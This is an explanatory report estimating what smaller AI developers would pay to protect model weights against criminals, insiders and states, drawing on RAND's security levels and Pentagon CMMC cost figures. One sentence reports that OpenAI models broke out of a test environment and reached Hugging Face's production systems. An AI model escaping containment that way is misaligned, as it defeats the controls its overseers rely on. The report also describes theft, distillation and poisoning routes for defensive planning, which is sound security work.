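# Whether smaller AI developers can afford to protect model weights against serious attackers

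## What is there to steal, and who counts as a serious attacker?

After training, an AI model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model predicts text or images well, and what the model can do depends on them. Weight security means keeping that file from people who have no right to it. The largest laboratories can spend heavily on this. Startups, university groups and non-profit institutes also train models, but there are no published prices for protection that would stop a criminal gang, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service, and it is unclear whether these smaller developers can afford it.

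Model weights can be copied like any other file, and the fewer there are, the faster they copy. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick and takes about 19 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A two-terabyte model takes about 44 hours on the same connection. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) assumed models in the terabyte range and counted their size as an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. A developer that trains small models has much less of this advantage.

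### What a thief gets

Training is the expensive part. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. By comparison, it put the cost of running a trained model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At half a cent, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), and RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

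A thief can also avoid or remove most of the safeguards on the original model. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, screen questions and answers with filters, and keep account records that let them ban users. The filters and accounts run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The refusals are built into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could do this and then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whoever holds the copy also doesn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push a company to deploy its model safely.

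Developers usually have more than one copy of the weights to guard. During training, they regularly save a copy, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose weeks of work if a machine crashes. A late checkpoint can be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes of attack, and notes that one such copy can undo otherwise thorough security.

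Checkpoints are part of the training pipeline, which also includes the data, the code, the outside software that the code relies on and the machines that run it all. A thief may want the pipeline for the methods it contains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, compares stealing these methods with stealing weights. Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they can also apply it to every later model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, lists a laboratory's inputs among the assets to guard because an attacker could poison them or use them to plant a backdoor. It also lists outputs, because a rival could train an imitation on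 them.

An open-weight developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Guarding copies of a published file has no value, so RAND left such models out. The developer still has unreleased checkpoints to protect, and its users trust that the file they download is the one it meant to publish.

### Five tiers of attacker

The cost of protection depends on which attackers it has to stop. RAND sorted attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these tiers, each building on the one below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the tier definitions in 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues use the same figures for the top tier.

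| Tier | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Answered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers firing at random | One person with some professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | SL2 |
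| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (an insider has far less) | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has legitimate access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies, on routine work | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception | SL4 |
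| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

Each of these budgets is a ceiling for one operation and excludes whatever the attacker already owns. RAND stresses that a state with a stock of undisclosed software flaws pays very little to reuse one, so raising the cost of a theft to $11 million does not by itself price out OC4. RAND also assumes that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the full $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, which is plausible given that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

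RAND's OC3 tier includes both an angry researcher who has a valid password but no budget and a gang of ten professionals. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

"Serious attacker" here means OC3 and above. Defence against weaker attackers is mostly what any careful company should do anyway, such as prompt software updates, strong authentication and encrypted storage. At SL3, the defender has to assume that the attacker is already inside or has access nobody expected. RAND doesn't include insiders in the threat SL2 is designed to stop, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

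At least one large laboratory, Anthropic, has set a security standard at the upper edge of OC3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers that this standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop. The list includes hacktivists, organised crime, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, but includes state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft later. Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

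RAND is less confident about what the higher security levels can stop. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time. The task force behind the *SL5 Standard* wants leading laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

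The tiers describe attackers' capabilities, not how likely they are to target a small developer. OC5 covers only a handful of operations by definition, and a state would be very unlikely to use one to steal a university's seven-billion-weight model. But OC4 operations are routine, and a startup with an unusually good cryptography or biology model is a plausible target. For most smaller developers, the practical question is probably whether they can reach SL3, and for a few, SL4.

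### How solid the tiers are

RAND based the scheme largely on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six came from national security posts in government and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts, and two were specialists in insider threats.

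The researchers used these interviews and the literature to compile 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They could show that most had been used in the real world. They included a few others, mainly attacks specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge. The experts helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each tier. Each score gave the rough likelihood that a single operation of that tier could make the attack work against an average technology company with basic defences.

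RAND used these scores to assign each defence against an attack to the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scored above 1 on that attack. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer aiming only for SL3 does not need to defend against those eight. RAND then adjusted the list of defences for each level in further rounds with the experts, and says this part followed no strict formula.

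The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 can do and on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Measures that reduced productivity were the most controversial. In one dispute, some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

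RAND also suspected that it may be understating the threat. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

This makes cost estimates for SL4 and SL5 less reliable than those for SL3. Most of the experts would have more or less endorsed the list of measures behind an SL3 estimate, but some contributors to the SL4 and SL5 lists thought them needlessly long, and others thought they had no hope of working. More careful arithmetic can't correct for that disagreement.

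### What attackers have taken so far

RAND counted one leak of a leading model, "and arguably two". Its references point to Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and a copy turned up on public download networks. Mistral, then less than a year old, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak involved a break-in, and both look like insider cases in RAND's terms. Spending money to keep outsiders off the network would not have prevented either one.

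The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights. This is only modestly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most intrusions by the most capable groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Criminals who sell or ransom what they steal tend to be discovered sooner, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't.

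The incidents of 2026 came close to model weights in different ways. In March, Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Anthropic said the release held no sensitive customer data, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models, and located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another startup. Nothing suggests that they obtained the model's weights. In July, according to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that several of its own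 models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where many open-weight developers publish.

Attackers can copy some of a model's capabilities without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, they ask the model a great many questions and train another model on the answers. This produces an imitation, usually a weaker one, and securing the weights does not prevent it. In September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

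In October, Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic, which invites outside researchers to test its systems, said the agents never reached source code, customer conversations or weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

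*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and said third-party applications are a problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have handled the problem better.

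The episode is consistent with a real barrier between Anthropic's office software and its weights, but it does not prove that the barrier would hold, since nobody has shown that Cathedral tried to cross it. A startup buys the same kinds of sales and personnel software, and an attacker who breaks into that software may well need only one stolen password to reach the startup's weights.

### What "afford" means for a smaller developer

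A smaller developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies models without the revenue or capital of the largest laboratories. Mistral was one at the time of its leak. Other examples are the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its OLMo models with their data and code, and the Stanford group that turned LLaMA into the instruction-following model Alpaca in 2023. A 30-person company that retrains an open model on hospital records also counts. A firm that only rents access to someone else's model does not count, because it holds no weights.

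Such an organisation can be short of cash, staff or speed. Cash pays for hardware, guards, software licences and audits, and is the only one of the three included in official cost estimates.

Staffing is harder. RAND asks for qualified security people to be available at all times, even at SL2. Staffing a single desk round the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before leave, or more than a fifth of a 20-person company. On-call duty or an outside service can reduce the number of staff needed. At SL3, however, the team needs direct experience with the persistent, well-resourced intruders that states employ, and at SL4 it must be able to discover unknown software flaws itself. Few people can do that work, and a startup must compete with governments and the big laboratories to hire them. At the highest level, even a rich developer may be unable to buy what it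 needs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

Security can also slow an organisation's work, a loss that doesn't show up in its security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels to constrain daily work little and SL3 to constrain it noticeably, while SL4 and SL5 would probably reshape how an organisation operates. They were writing about protecting research methods, which spread through conversations and documents. They expect less conflict with productivity when protecting weights, which can be kept in one place. Even so, a startup that depends on releasing before its rivals, or a university laboratory where students and visitors come and go every term, could afford SL3 and still decide that it cannot work under those constraints.

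## What does it cost to keep out criminals and insiders?

RAND did not price its security levels, but it described them in enough detail to price piece by piece. For example, it specified the number of days allowed for installing an update and, at SL3, the size of the security team.

### SL1 and SL2: mostly things a company can buy

A developer that rents machines from a large cloud provider gets guarded data centres as part of the service. The rest of SL1 is mostly settings and subscriptions: a second login factor, a firewall, antivirus software, encrypted weights and a log of who opened them. RAND advises organisations at this level to buy established security products, because tools they write themselves are more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them. The security team can be one person, who follows the news, looks for flaws at least once a year and handles simple breaches.

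At SL2 the weights stay on servers, so no researcher may keep a copy on a laptop. The developer must either block stray copies or regularly search its network for them. The encryption keys go into a key management system, which stores them centrally and releases them only to users who have proved their identity. Anyone working with the weights must log in with a physical security key and use it again after as little as a minute.

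Developers also have to install updates faster. SL1 allows two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. SL2 allows seven days for personal devices and 21 for production systems. Slow updating led to one of the breaches in RAND's collection, at the password manager LastPass. The attackers got in through media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier.

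Most of the new spending at SL2 goes on people and outside services. An accredited outside firm has to review the system and try to break into it before the developer can call it secure. The developer also has to check each supplier's security, send staff fake phishing emails, pay outsiders who report flaws, and pay for round-the-clock on-call cover. The office needs cameras, alarms and guards, though a landlord may provide them.

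### SL3: changing how people use the weights

At SL2 the whole development team can still have direct access to the weights. At SL3 even authorised staff work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy, and RAND suggests several designs. The developer can offer narrow services that take in text and return text, or that exchange only the intermediate numbers researchers need for further training. The security team has to vet these services carefully, because even a function that returns only one weight per call would let an insider copy the model by calling it billions of times.

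Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a machine with a cap on its output. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour and suggests that less than 1 percent of the weights' total size should be able to leave in a year. The most flexible design is a room with no network connection, where nobody may carry a storage device in or out, but it costs more and is harder to scale.

The output cap works much less well for small models. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight, because models compressed that far still perform decently. At four bits, a model with seven billion weights is 3.5 gigabytes, all of which could leave within a year at 400 kilobytes an hour. Limiting the loss to 1 percent of the model a year would require a cap of about 4 kilobytes an hour, or roughly a page of text. RAND concedes that the approach may stop working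 if much smaller models become dangerous. A developer of small models will probably have to rely on the narrow services or the isolated room instead.

Either choice takes engineering work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, which none of these designs allows outside the isolated room. A small team that relies on free tools would have to adapt or replace them.

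Some SL3 rules are easier for a small organisation to meet. RAND limits output-capped access to 100 people, access to the isolated room to 50 and the power to copy the weights to 20. A 50-person developer already meets the first two limits. Other rules are harder to meet with few staff. Two people must approve every change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out.

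The developer must also keep the weights on machines it shares with no other organisation. If the weights are in the cloud, they must be on a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, which hosts US government work. The developer must install critical updates on personal devices within two days and on production systems within seven.

To deal with insiders, the developer checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Wherever possible, the developer uses software to enforce the rules rather than relying on staff to remember them. For example, it disables USB ports for unapproved devices,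 because a $180 cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The developer then hires an elite red team of outside hackers to attack it. They get the source code, the system's design, an employee's login and substantial funding. They test two independent layers of defence separately, and each must hold even if the other has failed completely.

The largest cost is probably the developer's own security team. RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. Only one of them needs first-hand experience with state-level intruders.

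### The Pentagon's price for something similar

RAND's SL3 list includes two sets of requirements that the US government wrote for defence contractors. NIST SP 800-171, from the national standards agency, contains 110 controls for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the defence department's scheme for checking that contractors have implemented such controls. Its Level 2 covers the 110 controls, and Level 3 adds some stricter ones.

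CMMC Level 3 was still in draft when RAND wrote its report. The Department of Defense issued the final rule in October 2024 with an estimate of compliance costs, the closest thing to an official price for SL3.

| CMMC cost per organisation, 2023 dollars | Small entity | Larger entity |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 engineering, once | $2,700,000 | $21,100,000 |
| Level 3 engineering, every year | $490,000 | $4,120,000 |
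| Level 2 certification, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 assessment, three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| **Total over three years** | **$4.29 million** | **$33.6 million** |
| **Average per year** | **$1.43 million** | **$11.2 million** |

The totals and averages are calculated from the department's figures. They count the recurring cost three times, because the department defines it as annual and includes it from the first year in its worked example. From the fourth year on, a small entity would pay about $530,000 a year.

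The department had published the same engineering figures in its December 2023 proposal, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reveals updated cost estimates for CMMC implementation*. The department gives far more detail for the small sums than for the large ones. The assessment costs include $7 for the five minutes a specialist spends entering results in a database, while the $2.7 million is a single figure with no breakdown, which a footnote attributes to the department's own experts.

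There has also been little chance to check the estimate against real bills. Level 3 reviews were due to start in November 2027, but the department suspended the later phases of the scheme in July 2026, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors must still assess themselves against the 110 controls. The requirements may change, as a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the scheme in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

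### What the official figure leaves out

The department priced the certification of the 110 controls but not the controls themselves. It reasoned that defence contractors had already paid for the controls because they had been required to have them since the end of 2017. That was optimistic even for defence contractors. CSIS mentions a 2022 inspector general's review that found all ten of the research contractors it examined in violation. An AI startup that has never worked for the Pentagon would probably still have to pay for many of the controls.

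A separate official estimate fills this gap. In January 2025 three US agencies proposed rules on sensitive information for federal contractors in general, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (2025). *FAR Controlled Unclassified Information Rule Standardizes and Extends Cybersecurity Requirements*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the expected costs of the 110 controls for contractors outside defence. A small business would need 1,560 hours of labour at $95 an hour and $27,500 of equipment and software in the first year. Each later year would take 1,040 hours (half of one full-time job) and $5,000. The total is $383,300 over three years, or about $128,000 a year. The same calculation for a larger firm gives about $610,000 a year.

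Advocates for small business think official estimates of this kind are too low. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government, told the defence department so, according to its notice *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program Small Business Impacts* (2026). The Small Business Administration itself (SBA, 2026) spoke of compliance costs "approaching as much as $600,000", and CSIS puts the figure at about $594,000.

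The two official estimates, for the 110 controls and for Level 2 certification, add up to $488,000 over three years. If the SBA's figure covers a similar period, it is only about a fifth higher than that total. The SBA was also arguing for the suspension and quoting an upper limit, so the true cost for a typical small firm may well be lower. These costs are therefore fairly well established, and much less uncertain than the cost of the Level 3 engineering.

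It is harder to judge how well a scheme for contractors' information fits an AI developer. Defence contractors mostly have to protect documents and drawings that their staff need to read. RAND considers model weights easier to protect because nobody needs to read them, so most uses can go through a restrictive interface. But the weights are spread across a cluster of chips and constantly used by large amounts of code, much of it from outside the company. An AI developer therefore has to build hardened interfaces, cap outputs and watch for customers trying to extract the model. A contractor storing drawings has no reason to pay for most of these measures.

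CMMC also involves much less testing than SL3. For a small firm's Level 2 certification, the department allows for 120 hours of outside assessors' time, costing $31,234. The assessors check that the controls are in place, which takes much less work than a red team's attempt to steal the weights. Government inspectors carry out the Level 3 assessment, so the contractor pays only for its own staff's time. A private AI developer would have to pay both its assessors and a red team.

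The department and RAND also disagree about what Level 3 protects against. The department designed it to reduce the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-resourced intruders such as state-backed groups. RAND expected it to be useful against persistent attackers who don't work for a state. If RAND is right, contractors get less protection for their $2.7 million than the department intended.

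### An estimate for a 50-person developer

The Department of Defense's rule also gives hourly labour costs of $97.49 for a staff IT specialist and $116.87 for a senior one, including benefits. An outside specialist costs $260.28 an hour, including overheads and profit. Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, the staff specialist costs about $203,000 and the senior one about $243,000. These are rates for defence contractors, and someone who has fought state hackers will probably cost more.

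At these rates, SL1 costs a 50-person developer roughly $100,000 to $230,000 a year. The lower figure covers a half-time specialist, and the higher one covers a full-time specialist plus $27,500 of equipment and software.

SL2 costs between $600,000 and $1 million. The cheaper version includes two specialists, ten hours a week of outside on-call help, and one break-in test a year by two outsiders working for three weeks. The more expensive version includes four specialists who take turns on call, two such tests a year, and $80,000 of equipment and software. The staffing in both versions is an assumption, since RAND doesn't specify a team size for SL2.

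For SL3, the low and high estimates start from the same CMMC figure and differ mainly in the number of people.

| SL3, 50-person developer, average per year over three years | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3 with certification, small entity | $1.43 million | $1.43 million |
| The 110 controls | $0.13 million | $0.16 million |
| Security team | $1.01 million (5 staff specialists) | $5.83 million (24 senior specialists) |
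| Elite red team, once a year | $0.25 million (4 people, 6 weeks) | $1.35 million (10 people, 3 months) |
| **Total** | **$2.8 million** | **$8.8 million** |

The high estimate follows RAND's list as written. It assumes a red team about the size of the criminal operation that SL3 has to stop, and its figure for the 110 controls comes from the SBA's total. The low estimate assumes a security team of five, which is enough to share on-call duty. That is twice as many people as RAND's 5 percent rule alone would give, but fewer than RAND's minimum of two dozen.

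A developer with five security staff would not meet RAND's SL3 list. It could still argue that it had reached the same protection by other means, since RAND says its lists are not a complete standard and the best arrangement for a particular organisation may differ. Whether five people could stop a criminal syndicate is a matter of judgement, but their success is more plausible at a company with one model on one rented cluster than at one with many products.

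Both totals count some labour twice, because the CMMC figures include work that the security team could do. If the team took over everything in the $490,000 recurring sum, the estimates would fall to about $2.3 million and $8.3 million.

The estimates leave out other costs. If unshared machines in a reserved network cost 10 percent more than ordinary ones, they would add $100,000 to every $1 million of cloud spending. A developer with its own machine room would need people to sweep it for intruders, about once an hour in RAND's example. One guard post staffed around the clock at $30 an hour costs $263,000 a year. The estimates also leave out research time lost waiting for approvals.

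The choice between the CMMC figures for small and larger firms matters more than any of these. The department's lower estimate for small firms assumes that they have simpler networks and are likely to outsource their IT. This fits a 50-person developer that rents its chips reasonably well, but it may not fit one that runs its own large cluster. If that developer's network is as complex as a larger contractor's, its CMMC costs alone could rise from $1.43 million towards $11.2 million.

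The spending is also concentrated in the first year, which the averages don't show. In the low estimate, the first year costs about $4.7 million and the next two about $1.9 million each. A startup would have to find most of the money before the protection was in place, and possibly before the model had earned anything.

### Costs that stay the same for a smaller firm

The $8.8 million in the high estimate comes to about $175,000 for each of the developer's 50 employees. A larger company would pay far less per employee, mainly because RAND's staffing rule requires a security team of 24 people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. For companies of up to 480 employees, the team costs $5.83 million regardless of company size, which is $117,000 per employee at a company of 50 and $12,000 at a company of 480. Above 480 employees, the team grows with the company, so its cost per employee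 stays at about $12,000.

The developer's headcount also has little effect on the price of a red team, which depends on the attacker the team has to imitate and the complexity of the system. The cost of certification is nearly as fixed, because the department expects a larger entity to pay only about an eighth more than a small one for Level 2. Designing a narrow interface to the weights takes about the same work for ten researchers as for a hundred.

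Other costs are lower for smaller firms. Spending on security keys, laptops, training and background checks rises with the number of staff, and the premium for unshared machines rises with the number of machines the developer uses.

The CMMC engineering figures partly contradict the fixed-cost argument. The department expects a larger entity to pay about eight times as much as a small one, so it evidently thinks most of the engineering cost grows with the size of the network. But in many manufacturing industries a firm with several hundred employees still counts as small, and the department assigns it the same $2.7 million estimate as a firm of 20. The figures therefore don't show how the cost changes between 20 and 400 employees, the range that matters for most smaller developers.

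The argument therefore depends mainly on RAND's minimum of two dozen people. RAND was writing for frontier laboratories, and its experts disagreed about the details of SL3. If the minimum is too high for a company with a single model, the cost is much closer to the low estimate. Even then, much of the cost is fixed, because a 20-person developer would still need a red team and about five people to share on-call duty. The full $2.8 million would come to about $140,000 per employee at that developer, compared with $56,000 at a company of 50.

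A developer can reduce the costs that depend on its network by confining its weights to a few machines. CMMC allows a similar approach, in which a contractor certifies only an enclave, a closed-off section of the network that holds the sensitive material. Many of RAND's SL3 measures would still apply to the whole company, including background checks for all staff and an inventory of all software. The enclave would also need people on call at night.

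## What does it cost to keep out a state?

An SL3 system relies largely on software, and an intelligence service may know of undisclosed flaws in that software. RAND therefore assumes at its two upper levels that the attacker can get past any single program.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, RAND replaces software and general-purpose hardware with specialized devices wherever a failure would let the weights out. A device physically enforces the cap on outgoing data, and purpose-built equipment handles every outside connection. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chips use them. The developer also isolates the machines that store the weights and protects them against wiretaps and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, in which spies reconstruct data from the radio waves and other signals that electronics give off. Nobody may carry a phone or similar device near these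 machines.

Other SL4 rules affect how the company runs. Staff may use only approved programs. The developer must occasionally test employees' integrity, and its security team needs the authority to refuse other departments' requests for exceptions. The developer also has to vet its investors, so a startup that depends on outside investment may have to turn some of it down.

RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of breaking each layer, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. Nobody knows the real odds, and the calculation works only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that run on the same operating system, or that one administrator controls, may both fail to the same attack. A developer can avoid this by using different suppliers and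 dividing the work among different people, but a small team has few people to divide it among.

At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Someone supervises everyone who goes near the weights, including people with permission. Software and hardware must come from the developer or an extremely reliable source. The developer has no backup method for recovering its encryption keys, so losing a key could mean losing the model. Engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a product. The protection must match US government requirements for Top Secret/SCI material, which is intelligence with extra restrictions on who may see it.

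### The SL5 standard, from the outer wall to the chip

The 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns much of this into construction and purchasing requirements. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, because laboratories that want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 have to start on them now. Most of the remaining controls will come from existing government standards, mainly Impact Level 6, which the US defence department applies to cloud services that hold secret information.

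The buildings follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings where staff can handle secret intelligence without anyone outside seeing or hearing it. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Shielding blocks radio signals, and special power equipment prevents spies from learning about the machines' activity through the electricity supply. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

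The SL5 network sits inside this shell and is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection of any kind to outside networks. It can span several sites, including an office in a city far from the data centre. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. On this network, researchers can test new code fairly freely, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments.

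Inner sections called weight enclaves hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them to train, run or study the model. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may program interactively inside it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so transfers too large for the limit travel on encrypted drives. Each enclave also has to fit into a single facility. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could exchange training updates on encrypted drives once a day.

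The racks that hold the chips need their own shielding. It must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. The chips must encrypt what they send to each other and block unsigned code, even if an attacker controls their host computer.

Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. To get that clearance, employees fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and investigators interview them and their references. The developer screens them again every 13 months. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights.

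Staffing a site around the clock under the two-person rule would take 17,520 hours a year, or more than eight full-time jobs. At the Department of Defense's rate of $97.49 an hour for a staff IT specialist, that comes to $1.7 million. If people entered the site only during office hours, the cost would be about $400,000.

### What a developer cannot buy yet

The biggest gap is in the chips. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, when the AI chip itself should control it. Commercial manufacturers also don't design their chips to resist physical attacks. And current chips can't stop an attacker from extracting the weights by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin racks offer encryption across a whole rack, which may close part of the gap.

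Such features take years to develop, and a buyer has to ask for them before the manufacturer finalises the design. The largest laboratories may buy enough chips to influence the design, but a startup that rents a few dozen does not.

Today's AI hardware is also probably poorly defended against attacks that read secrets from its emissions or power use, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 security experts. Outside researchers find this hard to check because the hardware designs are secret.

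No filter reliably catches poisoned training data either. The SL5 draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until software, and sometimes a person, has screened it. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They also leave open whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a top state, even with several encryption devices in series.

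Some equipment, such as the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic, is reserved for governments and their contractors. Government security clearances might solve the vetting problem, but in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called the process too slow for the AI industry. Many of the industry's technical staff are also not US citizens.

### Where SL5 stands now

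RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was impossible is now partly out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that developers could build today with proven technology. The facility would only do inference, which means running a finished model. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

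RAND notes that the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) designed a similarly restricted data centre to resist a state. It has no networking and few people on site, and its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. They found that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside", so they removed every feature the job didn't require.

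A startup could not run an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant from such a facility, since its customers expect immediate answers and frequent updates. It might be able to serve a ministry or a hospital network that can wait. It would still have to train the model somewhere else, and RAND's design does not protect the weights there. RAND also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, which suggests that nobody has a working facility yet.

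The leading laboratories were well short of SL5 in May 2025, when Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. This estimate was a personal impression and is now a year and a half old. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists presentations on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

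### What a secure building costs

The building is the easiest part of SL5 to price, because the US government and its contractors have built SCIFs for decades. *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. A 2,000-square-foot room would therefore cost between $700,000 and $2 million.

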